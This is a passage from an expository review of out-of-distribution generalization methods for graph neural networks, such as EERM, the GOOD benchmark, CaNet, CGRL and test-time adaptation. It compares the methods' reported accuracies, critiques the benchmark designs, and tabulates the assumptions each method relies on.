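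The theory behind EERM assumes that some function of a node's neighbourhood predicts the label equally well in every environment, and that the relation between the label and everything else in the neighbourhood can change arbitrarily. Wu and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, a network has the lowest possible worst-case loss if it keeps all the stable information about the label and if its errors don't depend on the environment. The proof concerns real environments and doesn't show that edited copies of one graph are an adequate substitute.

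In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, EERM usually did better than ordinary training. For models trained on arXiv papers from before 2011, it raised accuracy on papers from 2018–2020 from 41.5% to 44.9% with GPRGNN and from 36.7% to 39.0% with GraphSAGE. But it lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy on papers from 2014–2016 by half a point. On university Facebook networks, a two-class task, EERM added 1.4 points on average, but no accuracy in the comparison exceeded 57%.

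### The GOOD benchmark

In *GOOD*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary training with nine other methods on 11 datasets. For each dataset, they chose one or two features that shouldn't determine the label, such as a paper's publication year. They then built separate tests for covariate shift, where the feature has different values in the training and test graphs, and concept shift, where the same values occur in both but go with different labels.

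VREx, one of the nine methods, applies the same variance penalty as EERM, but to environments that the benchmark supplies. The table shows results for a GCN on shifted data, with ROC-AUC for Twitch and accuracy in per cent for the other datasets. CBAS is an artificial graph with coloured nodes. EERM ran out of memory on ogbn-arxiv.

| Dataset and shifted feature | Covariate: ordinary | Covariate: VREx | Covariate: EERM | Concept: ordinary | Concept: VREx | Concept: EERM |
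|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, words | 64.9 | 64.8 | 62.0 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 63.1 |
| Cora, number of links | 56.3 | 56.3 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 60.6 | 58.4 |
| ogbn-arxiv, year | 71.1 | 71.1 | – | 67.3 | 67.4 | – |
| ogbn-arxiv, number of links | 58.9 | 59.0 | – | 63.0 | 63.0 | – |
| CBAS, colour | 76.0 | 77.1 | 52.9 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 64.3 |
| Twitch, language | 49.0 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 57.3 | 57.4 | 51.9 |
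| WebKB, university | 14.3 | 14.3 | 24.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 27.8 |

EERM beats ordinary training in three of the ten tests it completed, ties in one and does worse in six. It lacks real environments, but that can't be the only reason it does poorly, because VREx has them and still scores within 1.2 points of ordinary training in all 14 tests.

At least one method beats ordinary training in each of these 14 tests, but usually by less than two points, and the best method varies. Picking the best of several methods after seeing the test results will almost always show a small gain. Mixup, which trains on blends of different examples, does best on Cora when the number of links shifts, gaining 1.9 and 3.1 points, but it loses almost 18 points on CBAS under concept shift.

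No method recovered much of the accuracy lost to a large shift in node features alone. In one dataset, the graphs represent handwritten digits whose colour is irrelevant to their label. A network with ordinary training correctly classified 78.0% of the digits in colours seen in training and 28.6% in new colours. The best alternative method reached 29.1% on the new colours.

On molecules, a method's success depended on the kind of shift. DIR is designed to find the part of a graph that determines its label. When the relationship between molecule size and label differed between the training and test data, DIR raised the score for predicting HIV inhibition from 63.3 to 72.6. When the test molecules differed in size from the training molecules, it lowered the score from 59.9 to 57.1. On ZINC, a regression dataset, DIR's error on molecules with new scaffolds was 0.65, compared with 0.20 for ordinary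 training.

Gui and colleagues conclude that the methods can help, though not significantly, and that a method may help with one type of shift and not the other. For every method, they decide which version of the network to keep using labelled validation data from a shifted distribution, which users may not have. In the concept test on molecule size, selecting the network with this data raised the score of ordinary training from 44.8 to 63.3, twice the gain from switching to DIR. Anyone who has some labelled data from a similar shift should probably use it for validation before trying a new training method.

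### Moving nodes between clusters

The cluster-based method of Xia and colleagues avoids editing the links. It changes the vectors that the network computes for the nodes, just before the final classification step. The method first divides the nodes into clusters, with one penalty for separating strongly connected nodes and another for clusters of very different sizes. It then estimates each cluster's mean μ and standard deviation σ, and moves a node with vector z from cluster k to cluster j:

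z′ = σ_j · (z − μ_k)/σ_k + μ_j

In one dimension, suppose a node's value is 2.5 in a cluster with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, so it lies one standard deviation above the mean. If the new cluster has mean −1 and standard deviation 2, the node moves to 1, again one standard deviation above the mean. It keeps its label, so the classifier has to learn to give the same answer at 2.5 and 1. A further version adds random noise to the new cluster's mean and standard deviation.

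Moving a node into another cluster without changing its label trains the classifier to ignore clusters, which helps if they predict labels only in the training graph. In a homophilous citation network, however, papers in a tightly connected cluster often share a subject, so moving a neural-network paper into a cluster of theory papers teaches the classifier to disregard useful evidence.

Xia and colleagues tested the method on changes to the links. When they added 50% more links at random, the method raised GCN accuracy from 76.1% to 77.0% on Cora, from 65.4% to 67.7% on CiteSeer and from 72.6% to 73.8% on PubMed. The largest gain on Cora was 3.9 points, for the deeper GCNII with 75% more links.

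When networks were trained on one type of link between films and tested on another, the method raised GCN accuracy from 52.4% to 55.4% in one direction and lowered it from 59.0% to 56.7% in the other.

In the same comparison, EERM was less accurate than ordinary training in 13 of the 16 cases with added links on Cora and CiteSeer, even though its generators edit links during training.

### CaNet: inferring hidden environments

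CaNet tries to infer the environments instead of creating them. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts whether a social-network user likes basketball. Users with young friends may be more likely to play, but only because having young friends and playing basketball are both common at universities. The university is a confounder, a common cause that makes two otherwise unrelated things correlated.

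Suppose half of the training users are on a university network, where 90% have young friends and 60% play basketball. The other half are on a professional network, where the figures are 10% and 20%. Within each network, the age of a user's friends has no effect on whether the user plays. In the combined data, however, 56% of users with young friends play, compared with 24% of the others.

The standard correction, backdoor adjustment, estimates the chance of playing separately for each environment, then averages the estimates with fixed weights. With equal weights, the result is (60% + 20%)/2 = 40% for both groups, so the friends' age no longer affects the result.

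CaNet isn't given environment labels for the nodes, so each layer uses a node's current vector to estimate probabilities for K pseudo-environments, each with its own set of weights. The layer then combines the results from the K sets of weights according to these probabilities. Training adds a penalty to the classification loss when a node's probabilities differ from the uniform value of 1/K. This penalty is meant to make the pseudo-environments independent of the node's neighbourhood.

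This objective does not ensure that the pseudo-environments correspond to real ones such as universities. If the penalty had its full effect, every node would get the same probabilities, and averaging the K results would give the same output as one layer with averaged weights. The correction in the basketball example works only because the environments in the calculation are the actual common cause.

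The table shows accuracy in per cent for networks trained on arXiv papers from 2005–2014.

| Network | Training | 2014–2016 | 2016–2018 | 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 56.3 | 53.5 | 45.8 |
| GCN | CaNet | 59.0 | 56.9 | 56.3 |
| GAT | Ordinary | 57.2 | 55.1 | 46.2 |
| GAT | CaNet | 60.4 | 58.5 | 59.6 |

The gain of 10 to 13 points on the newest papers is large, but CaNet added only 1.0 to 1.4 points to the GCN's ROC-AUC on Twitch users from new regions.

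CaNet's highest accuracies come from a test with artificial features. Wu and colleagues kept the original words and labels of Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, and used a GCN with random weights to generate additional features from the labels and a domain number. They trained on three domains and tested on three others. On CiteSeer, CaNet raised a trained GCN's accuracy in the new domains from 74.9% to 94.6%.

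This test probably doesn't measure whether a network ignores unreliable features. The added features come from the correct labels, including those of the test papers, and can remain informative when the domain number changes. In Kipf and Welling's experiment, a GCN that used only CiteSeer's words was 70.3% accurate. It was trained on far fewer labels, but 94.6% still seems too high for a network that ignores the added features. With a GAT, CaNet was 95.3% accurate in the new domains, compared with 89.6% in the training domains.

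CaNet also raised the GCN's accuracy from 85.8% to 95.2% on CiteSeer papers from the training domains, so part of its advantage is unrelated to shift. Its layers have K sets of weights and treat a node's own vector separately from its neighbours' vectors, which makes the network more flexible than a standard GCN.

### CGRL and the newest comparison

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CGRL*, combine a network similar to CaNet's with more training penalties. CGRL estimates how much weight each of several branches should have for each node. Besides the classification loss, it has three penalties:

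- The first is for nodes of the same class whose vectors lie far apart.
- The second is for nodes of different classes whose vectors lie close together.
- The third is for a mismatch between the node's neighbourhood as first encoded and a version reconstructed from its final vector.

Lu and colleagues derive these penalties from a causal argument, in which the environment mixes unreliable information into the vectors. However, the first two penalties refer only to classes, not environments. In the citation example, the citation count helps group papers of the same subject in the training data, so both penalties could encourage the network to use it.

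Lu and colleagues tested CGRL and several earlier methods on eight of the GOOD node tests. One of the earlier methods, CIA-LRA, selects nodes using their neighbours' labels and makes the selected nodes' vectors more similar. The table shows accuracy in per cent. All methods use a GCN except in the last column.

| Shift | Ordinary GCN | CaNet | CIA-LRA | CGRL | Ordinary GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
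| Covariate: Cora, number of links | 55.8 | 57.4 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 55.3 |
| Covariate: Cora, words | 64.8 | 64.7 | 66.0 | 69.0 | 63.8 |
| Covariate: CBAS, colour | 78.6 | 81.0 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 65.2 |
| Covariate: WebKB, university | 16.1 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 23.0 | 31.5 |
| Concept: Cora, number of links | 60.2 | 60.3 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 61.4 |
| Concept: Cora, words | 64.3 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
| Concept: CBAS, colour | 82.1 | 83.2 | 94.5 | 85.3 | 74.5 |
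| Concept: WebKB, university | 27.5 | 26.3 | 36.7 | 39.3 | 25.7 |

Including the same eight tests with GAT as the base network, CaNet does better than ordinary training in eight of 16 comparisons and worse in the other eight. Its large advantage on new arXiv papers therefore doesn't carry over to these tests, and the 2022 finding still holds for CaNet.

CIA-LRA and CGRL beat ordinary training in all 16 comparisons, CGRL by 7.1 points on average. If other researchers can reproduce this, GOOD's conclusion no longer holds for the newest methods. There are several reasons for caution:

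- The comparison has no version of CGRL's network with ordinary training, so the gain could come from the architecture. Architecture can matter a great deal. On WebKB under covariate shift, replacing the GCN with a GAT adds 15 points without any change in training method, while CGRL adds 7 to the GCN.
- Lu and colleagues report accuracy only on shifted data, so it isn't clear whether CGRL copes better with shift or is simply more accurate everywhere.
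- Results for the same method can differ a lot between studies. EERM scores 52.9% on CBAS under covariate shift in Gui and colleagues' test and 40.5% in Lu and colleagues'.

CGRL also has the highest accuracy on the arXiv papers and on the citation graphs with artificial features. The figures for most of the other methods, including the standard deviations, match those in the CaNet paper to the second decimal place, so Lu and colleagues seem to have copied them and run only the newer methods themselves. Because the added features come from the labels, CGRL's 98.0% on CiteSeer has the same problem as CaNet's 94.6%.

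### Adapting to the test graph

All the methods so far finish training before the test graph arrives. GTrans, a test-time adaptation method from 2023, instead keeps the trained weights fixed and edits the test graph. It looks for changes ΔX to the features and ΔA to the links that solve

minimise over ΔA, ΔX: L_s( f(A + ΔA, X + ΔX) )

where L_s is a loss that doesn't need labels. Such a loss might, for example, be low when a node's vector hardly changes after the removal of a few links.

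This is the same operation as a gradient-based evasion attack, with the opposite aim. GTrans lowers L_s because this may also lower the classification loss. If small changes to the features can introduce prediction errors, other small changes may correct existing ones.

Whether this works depends on how the two losses are related. A small step of size η against the gradient of L_s changes the classification loss L_c by about

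−η · (∇L_s · ∇L_c)

The step helps only if the dot product of the two gradients is positive. Suppose ∇L_c is (1, 0) for two features and ∇L_s is (0.5, 2). The dot product is 0.5, so the step lowers the classification loss. If ∇L_s were (−0.5, 2), the dot product would be −0.5 and the step would raise the loss. A user can't calculate the dot product for the test graph, because L_c depends on the missing labels.

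A label-free loss can also reinforce existing errors. In the ten-neighbour example with four same-class neighbours, the network is wrong 74% of the time. A loss that rewards confident predictions would move the averages farther from zero and make the wrong predictions more confident.

ProGTA can repair the constant sensor fault in the earlier example by matching means and covariances, but this matching can reduce accuracy if the class proportions have changed. Suppose class A in that example grows from half of the nodes to 80%, which raises the overall mean from 0 to 0.6. The original classifier is still 84% accurate without any correction, but subtracting 0.6 from every value to restore the old mean lowers its accuracy to 71%.

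Since 2024, some methods have used a language model to label selected test nodes when the nodes have text, then trained the GNN further on those labels. This training uses evidence about the test graph instead of a guess about the shift, but the language model can mislabel nodes. If it makes the same mistakes as the GNN, for instance on papers that mix two subjects, the extra training will reinforce them.

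Hao and colleagues' method, from October 2026, combines one representation learned from labels with another learned without them. Training without labels may preserve information that wasn't needed to classify the training nodes but is useful after a shift. The combination helps only if the two representations fail in different situations.

### What has to stay the same

No method can handle every possible shift, because the same training data are compatible with many different test graphs. Wu and colleagues, in their paper on EERM, call the problem impossible to solve without prior knowledge or assumptions about the data.

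Unlabelled test data don't remove the difficulty. In the ten-neighbour example with equally large classes, the two classes' averages swap places when the number of same-class neighbours drops from six to four. Across the whole graph, the averages have the same distribution as before, but the old rule's accuracy falls from 74% to 26%. The averages alone therefore don't show whether to keep the rule or reverse it.

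A method could use the nodes' own features to infer which rule is right. A node's own feature tends to have the same sign as the average of its neighbours' features when six neighbours share its class, and the opposite sign when four do. But this inference is reliable only if the relation between a node's own feature and its class hasn't changed, and a method can't confirm that from the unlabelled data.

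Each method therefore depends on some property staying the same between the training and test graphs. The table lists that property for each method and how a user might check that it hasn't changed.

| Method | Assumption | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| VREx | The training environments differ from one another in the same way as the test data differ from them | Leave out one environment and test on it |
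| EERM | Editing links produces the differences that matter | Compare the edited copies with graphs from other years or regions |
| Cluster-based transfer | A node's cluster has no stable relation to its label | Measure how well clusters predict labels in several labelled graphs |
| CaNet | The pseudo-environments capture the real common cause | None without knowing the real environments |
| CGRL | Whatever groups nodes by class in training also does so in the test graph | Needs labels from a shifted graph |
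| GTrans | Changes that lower the label-free loss also lower the classification loss | Needs labels from a shifted graph |
| ProGTA | The shift moves node vectors in a similar way, and class proportions stay similar | Estimate class proportions from a labelled sample |
| Language-model labelling | The language model is right more often than the GNN on the selected nodes | Label some of those nodes by hand |
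| Combined representations (Hao and colleagues) | The two representations fail in different situations | Compare their errors on a labelled shifted graph |

The most direct way to check any of these methods is to hand-label a small sample of the test graph. With 100 labelled nodes, a user can estimate an accuracy of about 70% to within nine percentage points, which is enough to detect a serious failure. Choosing between two methods takes far more labels. If one is right and the other wrong on 20% of the nodes, measuring the difference in their accuracy to within three points takes about 850.

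When no test labels are available, a user can simulate the shift with older data, for example by training on papers up to 2015 and testing on papers from 2017. Gui and colleagues similarly designed their benchmark so that differences between the training environments resemble the later shift. But simulating a shift can't prepare a network for an unprecedented event. In Wu and colleagues' Bitcoin experiment, networks trained with EERM and networks trained the ordinary way both became much worse at finding illicit transactions after a dark market shut down, because nothing in the training data resembled the shutdown.
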